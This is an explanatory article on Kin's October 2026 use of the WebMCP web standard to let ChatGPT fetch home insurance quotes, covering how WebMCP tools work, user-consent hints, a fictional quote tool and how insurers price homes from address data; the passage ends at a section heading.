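# Kin's use of WebMCP to let ChatGPT shop for home insurance quotes

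## What did Kin open to ChatGPT in October 2026?

The American home insurer Kin (2026) announced on 23 October that it had enabled WebMCP in its online quoting. A homeowner can now ask ChatGPT to shop for home insurance and get a price for their house. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets an open web page offer named functions to an AI system through the browser. On sites without it, ChatGPT has to fill in the form roughly as a person would, by clicking and typing.

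About three weeks earlier, on 30 September, Kin (2026) had said that Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, was welcome to shop on its website. In October it went further and opened the quoting system it already ran for people to ChatGPT. According to Beinsure's *Insurtech Kin enables WebMCP to let ChatGPT shop for home insurance quotes* (2026), a customer can go from a request in ChatGPT to a quote ready for purchase within minutes, and Kin prices the home with the same data-driven process as before. Sean Harper, Kin's founder and chief executive, said the aim was to make it "incredibly easy" for the software to shop Kin when somebody types "Help me shop for home insurance".

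### The company

Kin, founded in 2016 and based in Chicago, sells insurance directly to homeowners rather than through independent agents. In June, Kin (2026) reported more than 250,000 home policies in force across 14 states: Florida, Georgia, South Carolina, Virginia, Alabama, Mississippi, Louisiana, Texas, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Missouri, Colorado, Arizona and California. Kin estimates that these states make up half of the American home insurance market. It focuses on areas with a high risk of catastrophe. Illinois is not on the list, so as of June, homeowners in Chicago could not buy a Kin home policy.

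Kin is a mid-sized company that reported revenue of $201.6 million for 2025, up 29% from 2024 (Kin, 2026). It began selling car insurance in Texas and Florida in January 2026 and also arranges home finance, but the ChatGPT connection is for home insurance.

Kin sells policies for two insurers that carry the risk, Kin Interinsurance Network and Kin Interinsurance Nexus Exchange. Its website calls them "carrier partners". Both are reciprocal exchanges, which means their policyholders insure one another while a separate company, here Kin, manages the business. More than 40 reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, back the two exchanges. A customer who buys through Kin holds a policy from one of the exchanges, and that exchange owes the money after a fire. People usually call Kin the insurer, and the distinction rarely matters to a shopper, but it does matter when somebody asks who is responsible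 for a price or a claim.

Kin has presented itself as an AI company for most of its life. In September 2017 it launched a recommendation platform that drew on more than 5,000 variables about the home and the customer, and advertised it as a replacement for traditional insurance agents (Kin, 2017). Kin still employs licensed insurance agents for customers who would rather have help than do everything online. The bigger change since 2017 is that, in the October arrangement, OpenAI's software asks the customer questions and presents the answer, while Kin supplies the price. Kin built and controlled the earlier platform.

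### Estimates, quotes and two kinds of agent

Much of what Kin announced depends on three home insurance terms that shoppers tend to use loosely. A carrier is the insurance company that sets the price and pays the claims. An agent is a licensed person or firm that sells insurance for one or more carriers. A marketplace is a licensed website that compares policies from several carriers.

An estimate is an approximate price that the insurer has not offered to honour. A quote is an insurer's price for a specific home and level of coverage, but it can still change after final checks, for example if the roof is ten years older than the records show. Even with a quote, the homeowner is not insured until the policy is bound, meaning put into force.

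Companies that sell insurance through ChatGPT differ in how firm a price they give there. EMARKETER's *Insurance shopping moves inside ChatGPT* describes a car insurance service from Experian, the credit-data company, that shows estimated rates from more than 37 carriers and then sends the user to Experian's own site. Insurify, a marketplace, collects a detailed driver profile in the conversation and returns a personalised estimate, but the user finalises and binds the policy with Insurify afterwards. Kin says its service gives ChatGPT something firmer, a personalised quote that the homeowner can go on to buy.

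An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user. ChatGPT can explain what a deductible is (the part of a loss that the homeowner pays), as a plain chatbot can, but it can also act as an agent by opening an insurer's website, entering the address and reporting the premium. The term can be confusing in insurance, where "agent" has long meant a licensed seller.

### One request, from the sentence to the price

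The coverage of Kin's announcement does not list the functions, or tools, that Kin's pages offer ChatGPT through WebMCP. OpenAI calls these "site tools". According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, an arrow appears in the browser's address bar when a site provides tools. Users with access can select it to see what each tool does and whether it can only read information or also make changes.

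Waniwani, a company that builds these connections for insurers, gives a hypothetical example of such a tool in Insurance Edge's *Quotes Within Apps Like ChatGPT & Claude Are The Way Ahead* (2026). The function, called "get_home_insurance_quote", declares five inputs and the result it will return. Kin's version may differ in name, number and detail.

OpenAI's general instructions and the reports about Kin together give a fairly complete path for a single request, though some steps are inferred rather than documented.

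| Step | What happens | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The homeowner opens the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and asks for help shopping for home insurance. | Documented by OpenAI; the wording of the request is Harper's example |
| 2 | The homeowner or ChatGPT opens Kin's website. | Inferred: ChatGPT can use a tool only on the page that provides it |
| 3 | ChatGPT asks permission to interact with the site and finds a tool that matches the request. | Documented as ChatGPT's general behaviour; inferred for Kin's pages |
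| 4 | ChatGPT asks the homeowner for the facts that the tool needs. | Reported by Kin, without the list of questions |
| 5 | ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it is about to send, where and why, and waits for approval. | Documented as a general rule; inferred for the details of a home |
| 6 | Kin's rating engine, the software that computes a premium, prices the home. | Inferred from Beinsure's report that Kin uses its existing quoting process |
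| 7 | The price appears on the page or in the conversation. | Documented in general; Kin reports a side-by-side display |
| 8 | The homeowner reviews the quote and buys on Kin's site. | Inferred |

The least certain step is getting ChatGPT to Kin's website. A tool is available to ChatGPT only while the relevant page is open, and Harper's sample request does not mention Kin. Either the homeowner must type in Kin's address or ChatGPT must pick the site from a web search, so an insurer can make its site easy to use and still not be among the sites ChatGPT tries. Waniwani counts discovery through search in WebMCP's favour, because an AI agent that is already searching the web finds the tools on the sites it visits, even if the customer has never heard of the company. That is plausible, but Waniwani sells the infrastructure, and in its statement it gives no figures on how often a general request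 for home insurance leads ChatGPT to a given insurer.

Getting a quote through ChatGPT is likely to take several short exchanges rather than a single request. OpenAI's rules require ChatGPT to ask before it shares personal information, and a home insurance quote needs at least an address. For sensitive information, ChatGPT asks immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the website or the task.

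If a site tool is unavailable, ChatGPT may still be able to use the website through the visible page. A homeowner who gets a Kin price from ChatGPT could have got it either way. The list of recently used tools, behind the same arrow in the address bar, would show whether ChatGPT used a site tool.

### Who can use it, and where the purchase happens

Beinsure reports that the connection works for paid ChatGPT users on the "browser-based" version, and that everyone else can get a quote from Kin directly. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's help page, which says site tools are available only in the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser, not in Chrome. In mid-September, Nabors (2026) also reported in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* that WebMCP worked in ChatGPT's built-in browser and, separately, in a Chrome trial.

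The feature had further limits when OpenAI introduced it in late August. Search Engine Journal reported that it worked only with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, that OpenAI had disabled it for GPT-5.6 Luna, and that it was unavailable in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI says access depends on the account and the selected model, and does not list a paid plan as a condition.

"Browser-based" could mean the browser inside the desktop app, in which case the accounts differ only on who needs a paid plan. It could also mean the remote browser described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which navigates public websites and enters information in forms. That browser is available on paid plans but not on Free or Go, the cheapest tiers, so it fits the word "paid" better. However, OpenAI's page on site tools does not list the cloud browser among the places where they work. OpenAI may also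 have widened access after publishing its help page and before Kin's announcement. The safest reading is the desktop app's built-in browser. Someone using ChatGPT on a phone or in an ordinary Chrome tab may not be able to reach Kin's tools. The home must also be in a state where Kin sells insurance.

The reports on Kin describe ChatGPT gathering prices, doing the repetitive steps of shopping, and getting as far as a quote "ready for purchase." None describes it binding a policy. The homeowner most likely completes the purchase on Kin's website, perhaps with a call to one of Kin's licensed insurance agents.

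The handover should at least be short. With a ChatGPT app, a company's service that the user connects to inside ChatGPT, the customer typically gets prices in the conversation and then moves to the company's site to pay. With site tools, the company's page is already open. OpenAI describes the user and ChatGPT working on the same live page, within the same signed-in session, so the homeowner could review the quote and continue there. OpenAI's rules would also let ChatGPT make a purchase once the user confirms it, but it is unclear whether Kin offers a tool for that, since the announcement as reported concerns quotes.

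### What Kin says it found in its tests

Kin tried its quoting with two AI agents, Muse and ChatGPT. *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Muse had reached the top of the App Store by late September. According to results relayed by Beinsure, Muse retrieved quotes after asking homeowners "only a handful of questions", and ChatGPT gave consumers a clear side-by-side comparison of home insurance prices, also with few requests for information.

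The Muse result is probably weak evidence about WebMCP. Kin was already welcoming Muse to its site in September, before it announced WebMCP, and Beinsure presents the October integration as building on that earlier testing. If Muse used Kin's ordinary web pages, the short list of questions comes from Kin's quoting process, which relies heavily on data the company can look up about a house. WebMCP's own contribution would then have to be in speed or in fewer mistakes on the form. Comparing the same AI agent on the same site with and without WebMCP would measure that, but neither reported result is such a comparison.

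Beinsure's summary of the news mentions comparing coverage options in ChatGPT but does not specify what was compared. This could mean one Kin policy at two deductibles, or Kin against other carriers, which is what most people mean when they ask for help shopping. Comparing carriers is much harder because ChatGPT would also need firm prices from the other carriers for the same coverage on the same house, and some insurers and marketplaces block AI agents.

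Kin's reported results do not say how many requests it ran, for how many houses or in which of its states. They include no failure rate, no exact count behind "a handful" and no sales. They also don't show whether the price a homeowner got through an AI agent matched the price from filling in the form. That comparison would help a buyer most, and Kin is well placed to make it because both prices come from its own system. It could enter a few hundred houses by hand, send the same houses through ChatGPT and compare the premiums. For now, the tests support only the conclusion that getting quotes through ChatGPT can work, and that rests on the word of Kin, which sells the insurance.

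### First at what?

Kin claimed in the title of its October release to be the first U.S. home insurer to enable WebMCP for AI shopping. The claim appears correct based on the available record, but only with all of its qualifiers.

The qualifier "U.S." is needed because Tuio, a Spanish digital insurer that sells home and life policies, was already offering quotes through WebMCP. On 9 September, about six weeks before Kin's announcement, Waniwani said that Tuio, the French mortgage broker Pretto and the Swedish pet insurer Lassie were offering personalised quotes to AI agents this way, with Tuio's quotes priced by its own engine. *AI leap allows insurer websites to quote directly to LLMs* (Hughes, 2026), published in the British trade press the same day, reported that AI agents could now obtain real quotes from websites without the customer having to find or install an insurer's app.

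The words "home insurer" also matter because Neptune, the largest private flood insurer in the United States, opened its own route for AI agents such as Muse at the start of October, according to Beinsure's *Neptune Insurance brings flood insurance shopping to AI agents* (2026). Standard American home policies exclude flood, so Neptune's product is separate from home insurance. A company can also let AI agents use its site without WebMCP.

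"Enable WebMCP" is slightly ambiguous. According to Waniwani's statement, WebMCP has been on by default since August for websites that run behind Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. If so, an American home insurer on Cloudflare might have had some WebMCP function on its pages before October without announcing it or even noticing. But an insurer has to build a function that returns a personalised premium, and Kin's claim makes most sense as a claim about that kind of function.

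Kin was not the first to offer American home insurance quotes in ChatGPT, so the claim that it was first is false unless it specifies WebMCP. Nsure, a Florida marketplace, had already launched a ChatGPT app that shows quotes from several insurers after the user completes a single form, with the purchase continuing on Nsure's website, according to Coverager's *Nsure launches ChatGPT app for home insurance quotes*. Insurance Journal's *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes* (2026) reported on 3 August that Plymouth Rock Home Assurance of Boston claimed to be the first U.S. insurer to offer home insurance directly through ChatGPT. Recamara (2026), in *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents*, presented Kin as joining Liberty Mutual and others already in AI-assisted distribution.

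Both companies' claims to be first can be true, since Plymouth Rock's is about offering quotes in ChatGPT at all and Kin's is about one technical way to get a quote. The two companies also hardly compete for customers, because Plymouth Rock's service covers Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Connecticut, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where Kin sold no home insurance as of June.

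## How does WebMCP let an AI agent use a website?

Without WebMCP, an AI agent has to figure out how a website works from what is on the page. It reads the page's code or takes a screenshot, picks out what looks like the right button or field, simulates a click or typing, and checks what changed. According to *WebMCP, Web 문서를 읽는 AI 에이전트에게 사용 가능한 기능을 도구로 알려주는 웹* (2026), an introduction for Korean developers, AI agents also search the accessibility tree, an outline of headings, fields and labels that browsers build for screen readers. A layout change can break this process.

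Clicking through a website is slow because the model has to process the page again after almost every action. Models handle text and images in units called tokens, and providers generally charge by the token. VentureBeat described AI agents using thousands of tokens just to find a search bar. Yet even nekuda, which sells WebMCP software and so has an incentive to criticize the older method, wrote that ChatGPT's built-in browser already works "really well" this way. The company did complain, in *🚨 Breaking 🚨 ChatGPT Now Supports WebMCP* (nekuda, 2026), that the browser is painfully slow, can make mistakes, and leaves site owners unable to see what it is doing.

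A home insurance form is hard for an AI agent to fill in because it is long and some questions depend on earlier answers. A question about a pool fence may appear only after the homeowner has said there is a pool. Google's guide for developers (2026) mentions two smaller problems: it may be unclear whether a name field is for the full name or only the first name, and agents may not understand a date picker designed for people. The homeowner will find out if the agent gets stuck, but may not notice a wrong answer. If the agent picks "metal" instead of "tile" from a list of roof materials, the form still goes through and the insurer returns a price based on the wrong roof.

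Small error rates also add up over a long form. If an AI agent got each step right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete a 40-step form without a mistake only about 67% of the time (0.99 to the 40th power). A method that works well on a search box can therefore do badly on an insurance application, though these numbers are only an illustration and a real agent will notice and fix some of its errors.

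WebMCP can replace those 40 steps with a single call, but it doesn't help if the AI agent has the facts wrong. If the homeowner never gave the age of the roof and the AI agent guesses, the insurer will base the quote on that guess.

### From registration to reply

A website already has code for everything a visitor can do on it, such as searching, filling a cart or asking for a price. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, describes how a page turns that code into tools for AI agents.

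The page's script first registers the tool with the browser by calling a function named registerTool. It passes in four main things: a name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema and the function to run. The input schema lists the facts the tool accepts, the type of each and whether it is required. It uses JSON Schema, a common format for describing data. The April 2026 draft allows a tool without a schema, but a tool that quotes home insurance would be of little use without one. The browser rejects a tool if its description is empty or if another tool on the page has the same name.

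The AI agent then gets a list of the page's current tools from the browser. The page can add or remove tools while it is open. For instance, an insurer could offer a tool for changing the deductible only after there is a quote.

To make a call, the model behind the AI agent compares the user's request with the tool descriptions, chooses a tool and writes values for its inputs, so the wording of the descriptions matters a lot. In its security guidance for WebMCP developers, Google (2026) recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description, 150 for the description of each input and 1,500 for what the tool returns. A premium, the main coverage limits and the deductibles would fit in 1,500 characters, but the full policy would not.

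The browser passes the call to the page and runs the page's function there, with the user's existing login and any unfinished work on the site. When the function finishes, it returns a result to the AI agent, which continues the conversation. The function doesn't have to finish immediately, because the draft lets the agent wait for the result.

An insurer's function on the page would probably be short. It would send the homeowner's answers to the server that already prices quotes for the ordinary form, so the rating engine would not have to move. In a notice on Chromestatus, Google's tracker for new browser features, the Chrome team hoped that most scripted tools would be "thin wrappers" around code that sites already have. Beinsure reports that Kin prices these quotes with its existing process, which fits that pattern.

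### Scripts and annotated forms

Developers can also create a tool without writing a script. They only need to add a tool name and a description to an existing web form, according to *Declarative API*, Google's instructions for this method (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026). The browser works out the input schema from the form's fields. A drop-down list becomes a fixed set of allowed values, and a required field becomes a required input. The developer can describe each field for the AI agent; otherwise, the browser uses the label that people see.

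When an AI agent calls a form tool, the browser brings the form into view, fills in the fields and outlines it with a dashed line. The site's code can detect that an AI agent triggered the submission and return the result, or an error message about an invalid answer, directly to the agent. An insurer could also use that information to count how many of its quotes come through AI agents and how many of those customers buy.

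Labelling a form takes much less work than writing a scripted tool, but it works better for a single form than for a quoting process that spans several pages. Google warns that highly complex sites will probably need extra code or some restructuring. Form labelling is also less settled than scripted tools, and its section in the April 2026 draft was still a placeholder.

An insurer that embeds a software vendor's quote form in a frame would have to change its page before ChatGPT could use a tool on it. Companies often embed other firms' forms this way, but Chrome by default blocks tools in frames that come from another site, and OpenAI does not support tools that only embedded content provides.

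### When the user has to approve

Asking for a quote doesn't commit the homeowner to anything, but it sends their address and other personal details to a company. Under WebMCP, how the site built its tool partly determines when the homeowner has to approve sending those details.

By default, the browser fills in an annotated form and waits for the user to click Submit. The homeowner can check the roof material and the year of construction before the insurer receives them. A site can remove this pause with the toolautosubmit attribute, which submits the form as soon as the AI agent calls the tool.

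A scripted tool has no Submit button for the user to press, but the site can attach hints to it. One, consequentialHint, marks a significant or irreversible action, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the browser or the AI agent can ask the user first. Another, readOnlyHint, marks a tool that changes nothing. The site supplies both hints itself, and the maker of the AI agent decides how much weight to give them. Even a tool accurately marked as read-only can receive somebody's home address, because neither hint covers privacy.

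The draft also contains a function, requestUserInteraction, that lets a page pause a tool partway through and ask the user a question. In the April text, the function's inner workings were still marked "to do", and in September Google said that how to manage consent between the parties was under discussion.

For a ChatGPT user, most of the protection comes from OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT asks before sharing personal information, and before every call it reviews the tool and the data the tool would receive. If a tool requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT asks the user to verify the request. That should cover a roof date that ChatGPT found in an inspection report in another tab. Under OpenAI's policy, text in a website's tools cannot approve a sensitive action on the user's behalf. The policy does not establish how well these safeguards would hold up against an attacker.

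### An invented quote tool

The tool, house and prices below are fictional. The tool follows the format of the flight-booking example in *Imperative API*, Google's instructions for scripted tools.

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "get_home_quote",
  description: "Get an annual price to insure a house.
    Does not buy or start a policy.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
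    properties: {
      address:    { type: "string" },
      occupancy:  { type: "string",
                    enum: ["primary", "second_home", "rental"] },
      roof_year:  { type: "integer",
                    description: "Year the current roof was installed" },
      deductible: { type: "integer", enum: [1000, 2500, 5000] }
    },
    required: ["address", "occupancy", "roof_year"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: false },
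  execute: requestQuoteFromServer
});
```

A homeowner in Tampa asks for a price. The AI agent finds the tool, sees that it needs the year of the roof, asks for it, and makes this call:

```
{ "address": "12 Example Street, Tampa, Florida",
  "occupancy": "primary",
  "roof_year": 2016,
  "deductible": 2500 }
```

The page's function passes these values to the insurer's server and returns the following:

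```
{ "annual_premium": 3140,
  "dwelling_coverage": 410000,
  "deductible": 2500,
  "hurricane_deductible": 8200,
  "flood_covered": false,
  "subject_to": "roof inspection" }
```

The schema prevents some mistakes. The AI agent can see that "rental" is an allowed answer and "Airbnb" is not, and that the roof question needs a year instead of "about ten years old". But the schema would accept 2016 even if the roof was replaced in a different year. The readOnlyHint is false because an insurer would normally save the quote and the customer's details.

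The reply contains an ordinary deductible of $2,500 and a hurricane deductible of $8,200, which is the amount this homeowner would pay toward hurricane damage before the insurance covers the rest. If the AI agent reports only the premium and the $2,500 deductible, the homeowner will get a misleading idea of the policy, even though the price is correct. WebMCP gives the agent both deductibles but doesn't specify which figures it must report. An insurer can reduce the risk by showing the full quote on the page at the same time.

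Kin's own tool may look quite different, and the reports on Kin's announcement don't include any definitions. But WebMCP makes tool definitions hard to keep private, because the page has to provide them to the browser before any AI agent can use them. A developer could check the tool list in ChatGPT's address bar or use Google's Model Context Tool Inspector, a Chrome extension that displays a page's tools and their schemas. The schema would show which answers Kin requires from an AI agent, and therefore how many questions are in the "handful of questions" mentioned in its test results.

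### Clicking, MCP and WebMCP

WebMCP takes its name and the structure of its tools from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A company that uses MCP runs a program on its own server that offers tools to AI systems. The AI system connects directly to that server, without using the company's web pages. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes an MCP app as a set of such tools plus an interactive display that ChatGPT can show in the conversation.

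The draft specification compares a page that uses WebMCP to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's own script. However, InfoQ (2026) notes that WebMCP works entirely on the user's side and leaves out MCP features that make sense only on a server. According to MCP Playground, a site for developers, a WebMCP tool needs neither its own server address nor a separate login procedure.

| | Clicking through pages | MCP tool on a server | WebMCP |
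| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the code runs | The site's ordinary page code, in a browser that the AI agent operates | On the company's server | In the open web page, which can call the company's server |
| Whose login the AI agent uses | The user's, if the user has signed in to that browser | A separate connection to the user's account, if the tool needs one | The user's existing session on the page |
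| What the user must install | Nothing from the site, but an AI product that can operate a browser | The user or a workspace administrator connects the company's service to the AI product | Nothing from the site, but a browser and an AI agent that support WebMCP |
| What the site controls | The page, but not how the AI agent interprets it | The tools, their results and any display in the conversation | The tools, their results and the page the user sees |

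*WebMCP*, an unofficial community guide to the standard, criticises server tools for bypassing the page and forcing developers to rebuild the user's login and current state on a server. WebMCP's advantage here matters less for a first home insurance quote, because a new customer has no account with the insurer and so no login to share. It would matter more to someone returning to a saved quote or changing an existing policy.

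Server tools have the advantage of not needing an open page. Google designed WebMCP mainly for a person who is at the browser while the AI agent works, and says only that it may be possible to run the tools without a visible browser. A server tool would be better for a homeowner who wants ChatGPT to check prices every month, or who asks from a phone. An insurer can offer both kinds of tool, since both can pass the same answers to the same rating engine.

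### Who wrote the standard, and how settled it is

WebMCP came out of work at Google and Microsoft. In July 2025 David Bokan, a Google engineer, announced plans to build a prototype under the name Script Tools API (Bokan, 2025, *Intent to Prototype*). On 13 August 2025 he published the first public explanation of WebMCP with Khushal Sagar and Hannah Van Opstal of Google and Brandon Walderman, Leo Lee and Andrew Nolan of Microsoft. The draft credits two developers, Alex Nahas and Jason McGhee, for sharing their early experience of building such tools. McGhee had made a proposal with the same name before the work moved to a standards group.

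That group is the Web Machine Learning Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. One editor of the draft is from Microsoft and two are from Google. Although the document carries the W3C's name, it is a community group's draft report. It is not a W3C standard or on the formal track to become one.

The draft changed substantially during 2026. Google's Chrome team released an early preview on 10 February, according to the W3C Community Group. The group dropped two functions in March, replaced the method for withdrawing a tool a few weeks later, and then moved the whole interface to a different place in the browser, according to Nabors. A site that had built its tools for the February preview would have had to rewrite some of that code. Kin adopted WebMCP after those changes, but Google still warns developers to expect more.

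Brosset (2026) stressed in February that Google and Microsoft were working closely together on WebMCP. By September Nabors was less sure of Microsoft's commitment, because Microsoft had left WebMCP off by default in its Edge browser. Edge does have a public trial, which Microsoft's *WebMCP* listed as ending on 17 November 2026.

Reviewers at the W3C have raised a more basic objection. W3C TAG's *Incubation* records a discussion by the Technical Architecture Group in which one position was that sites could supply the same information through the accessibility tree. An insurer could then help both blind customers and AI agents by labelling its form properly. This is a good argument for simple pages, and annotated forms already do some of this by reusing the labels that people see. The argument is weaker for a long quoting process, because the accessibility tree describes single buttons and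 fields, while a tool can represent the whole job of getting a price. The reviewers also raised a concern that counts against this approach: some developers already fill accessibility labels with text meant for AI agents, which gets in the way of people who use screen readers. One participant expected privacy abuses, but the group was still positive overall.

The unofficial guide listed the following support on 5 November 2026.

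| Browser or AI product | State of support |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Supported |
| Chrome | Public trial, from version 149 |
| Edge | Public trial, from version 150 |
| Brave | Experimental, in its AI assistant Leo |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses | Planned, off by default |
| Firefox | Position under discussion |
| Safari | Position under discussion |

In this kind of public trial, a website registers with the browser's maker, which then turns the feature on for that site's visitors. Google planned to run the Chrome trial through version 156 and estimated that WebMCP would become a regular feature in version 157. Even in a browser that supports WebMCP, a page's tools do nothing until an AI agent calls them. For a homeowner in late 2026, ChatGPT's desktop app is the clearest example of a product that includes both such a browser and an agent.

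### Shopify's storefronts

The largest deployment so far is in online retail. Shopify, which provides the software behind other companies' web shops, added WebMCP tools in August to every storefront built with Liquid, its standard page-template system. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026), published on 5 August, gave 21 August as the effective date. Shop owners did not have to install anything. Hydrogen, Shopify's kit for custom-built shops, also received the tools, and Shopify's *Web MCP tools* explains how the developers of those shops can turn them off.

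Each Shopify shop offers ten tools that let an AI agent search the catalogue, look up a product, show a particular size or colour, change the cart, answer questions from the shop's policies and take the shopper to the checkout. Shopify runs these tools in the tab that the shopper is looking at. If a shop opens a side panel when a shopper adds an item to the cart, the panel also opens when the agent adds one.

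Shopify could do this for all its shops at once because they share the same software and need much the same functions. Each home insurer has its own questions, rating engine and list of states, so each has to build and maintain its own quote tool or hire a firm to do it. A shop's tools are also easier to get right, because a pair of shoes usually costs the same for every buyer, while the price of a home policy depends on every answer the applicant gives.

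The deployment put tools on a great many sites, but it does not show that shoppers use them. When Shopify announced it, only AI agents in browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, could call the tools, and only through a trial. OpenAI added support to ChatGPT's desktop app about three weeks later.

### How much faster or more reliable is it?

OpenAI promises in its *WebMCP Challenge*, a contest for developers, that AI agents will complete tasks faster, more accurately and more reliably with WebMCP than by clicking. Google and Shopify make similar claims, but none of the three companies gives figures in these materials.

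InfoQ reported that one developer had cut token use by roughly 90%. A large saving is plausible because the AI agent no longer has to process a new picture or copy of the page after each click. But the percentage depends heavily on how the agent read pages before, since one that sent a full screenshot at every step can save far more than one that read a trimmed-down text version. The saving also goes mainly to whoever pays for the model, which in Kin's case is OpenAI or its subscriber, while Kin gains only if more homeowners get as far as a quote.

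nekuda says it built the first WebMCP benchmark and that it proves the method fast and accurate. Its newsletter gives no results, and nekuda sells the tools that the benchmark favours. Google's plans for the Chrome trial include collecting data on how often AI agents use tools and how long the calls take. That would help with speed, though not with whether the AI agent entered the right facts.

For insurance, how often an agent enters a wrong answer and still gets a quote matters more than its speed or token use. A test comparing WebMCP with clicking through the form would therefore have to check every value the insurer received, not just the premium. WebMCP should lead to fewer errors from misreading the form, such as choosing the wrong item in a drop-down list. It has no obvious advantage when the agent misunderstands the homeowner, and completing the form faster may give the homeowner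 less chance to catch those mistakes.

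## How can an insurer price a home from a few answers?

Once an insurer has a home's address, it can look up most of what it needs to set a price, because data vendors and public offices already hold records of the building's age, size and construction. A ZIP code alone is only enough for an estimate. Kin's cost calculator for Missouri, for example, takes a ZIP code and two ranges of coverage and shows the middle half of the premiums Kin has quoted for matching requests. Kin warns that the result doesn't reflect the particular house and isn't an offer of insurance.

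Kin's *The fewer home insurance questions, the better* names dozens of vendors, public records and property listings as the company's sources. Software called Maestro collects the data and fills in the application, while an AI system called Kinfidence scores how far Kin can trust particular items. If the software can't verify something, an employee checks it. Kin advertises more than 10,000 data points, but says it can almost always fill in ten property details itself: year built, floor area, number of storeys, number of bathrooms, roof shape, roof material, foundation type, foundation shape, exterior walls and overall quality. Other insurers can buy much of the same information. Verisk (2022), a large data vendor, offers most of these fields but cautions that the information varies by property.

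Kin also documents its use of location in *Why granular data matters in insurance*, which mentions the distance to fire stations, local records of wind, rain and tides, and aerial images that show a home's condition. It doesn't list distance to the coast separately, though tide and storm records would capture some of the same risk. Bankrate's review of Kin adds permit data, which may show when an owner replaced the roof.

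Some of the facts are about the customer, and Kin's guide to quote applications covers birth dates, past claims, gaps in coverage and the insurance score, a number that insurers derive from credit history. An insurer may ask for these or obtain them itself. Kin's *Florida home insurance made easy* says that a previous owner's claims can also raise the price. Kin promises on the Florida page to give a quote without a Social Security number, but a credit check is still possible because companies can often find a credit record from a name, address and birth date.

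### From a base premium to a price

Kin's web pages list what goes into the price but not how much each fact counts. The rating engine determines that. In its simplest form, it starts with a base premium and multiplies it by a factor for each relevant fact, above 1 to raise the price or below 1 to lower it.

*U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft white paper by state insurance regulators on the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force, divides a premium into expected losses, the cost of handling claims, other expenses, and an allowance for profit and contingencies. Expected losses are usually the largest part. Insurers typically estimate common losses, such as fire and water damage, from past claims, and may use catastrophe models for hurricanes and wildfires. They then adjust the price for features of the home and the customer, and need evidence that each feature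 is linked to higher or lower losses. For instance, homes with clay tile roofs usually have lower premiums than homes with architectural shingles because clay tile tends to resist fire better.

State regulators review these rates, some before the insurer can use them and some afterwards. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation counts adding, changing or deleting a rating factor as a type of rate filing. Regulators also check later that insurers are charging the rates they filed. An AI agent can therefore lower an insurer's price only by choosing different coverage or entering different facts, not by haggling.

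A new rate filing can change the price of insuring a house even if nothing about the house has changed. Florida's regulator held a public hearing on Kin's proposed rates on 30 March 2023, announced in *Kin Interinsurance Network Public Rate Hearing* (Bequer, 2023). Carrier Management (2023) reported that the increase affected about 27,150 homeowners and averaged $1,395 a year. Neither source lists the factors Kin uses to set its rates. By 2026 Kin was telling Florida shoppers that its prices had dropped and that an old quote might be out of date.

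Filed rates don't explain Kin's prices in every state. According to Kin, one of its exchanges operates as a surplus lines insurer in Louisiana, and the other does so in Mississippi and Virginia. Surplus lines insurers cover risks that the ordinary market avoids, and states generally don't review their rates.

The following example is invented, and so are its factors. A house has a base premium of $2,000. Its old roof has a factor of 1.25, its storm protection a factor of 0.80, and the owner's choice of a higher deductible a factor of 0.90:

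$2,000 × 1.25 × 0.80 × 0.90 = $1,800

If the application wrongly records a new roof, with a factor of 1.00, the result is:

$2,000 × 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.90 = $1,440

The quote is now $360 a year too low. Because the factors multiply, the same mistake has a larger effect on a more expensive policy. With a base premium of $5,000, the quote would be $900 too low. A real rating engine has many more factors and may price wind, fire and water damage separately. If it does, storm shutters would reduce only the wind part of the premium.

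### When an inspection finds the error

Kin can sell a policy before anyone has inspected the house. According to its *What to expect in an inspection* (2024), Kin requires inspections only after binding the policy, and only for some homes, such as older ones and those in high-risk areas. Homeowners often do the inspection themselves with a phone, which takes about 20 minutes and includes photographing all four sides of the house, the plumbing and the electrical panel. They have seven days to complete it.

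In the invented example, a photograph of a worn roof might lead Kin to ask for proof of its age. If Kin then applied the correct factor, the premium would rise to $1,800, 25% more than the homeowner agreed to pay. Kin's *Home insurance inspection* says insurers may also require repairs, and may cancel the policy if the owner doesn't make them. The next insurer will ask about a cancellation, so the error could make other coverage harder to find.

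An old roof can also make a house ineligible. Kin's *Insurance inspection resources* explains that a Florida homeowner whose roof is at least 15 years old can pay for an authorised inspection. If the roof has five or more years of useful life left, the house may qualify for Kin's HO-3 policy, the most common type of home insurance. A homeowner who received a quote of $1,440 based on a "new" roof might find that Kin won't offer that policy at any price.

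Homeowners have some protection against late cancellation, though the rules vary by state. In Connecticut, an insurer can generally cancel a policy more than 60 days old only for reasons such as nonpayment, material misrepresentation or a substantial change in risk, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Understanding How Insurers Evaluate Roof Risk*. Errors can also hurt the homeowner, as when an aerial image predates a new roof. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Consumer Advisory* (2026) recommends sending the insurer receipts or contracts, and says many insurers will review updated information.

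An inspection may still miss a wrong roof date. Kin tells homeowners to photograph the roof from the ground, and those photos can show missing shingles but not the year the roof was installed. If nobody catches the mistake before a claim, the homeowner could face a dispute over who is legally responsible for the answer.

### What the price leaves open
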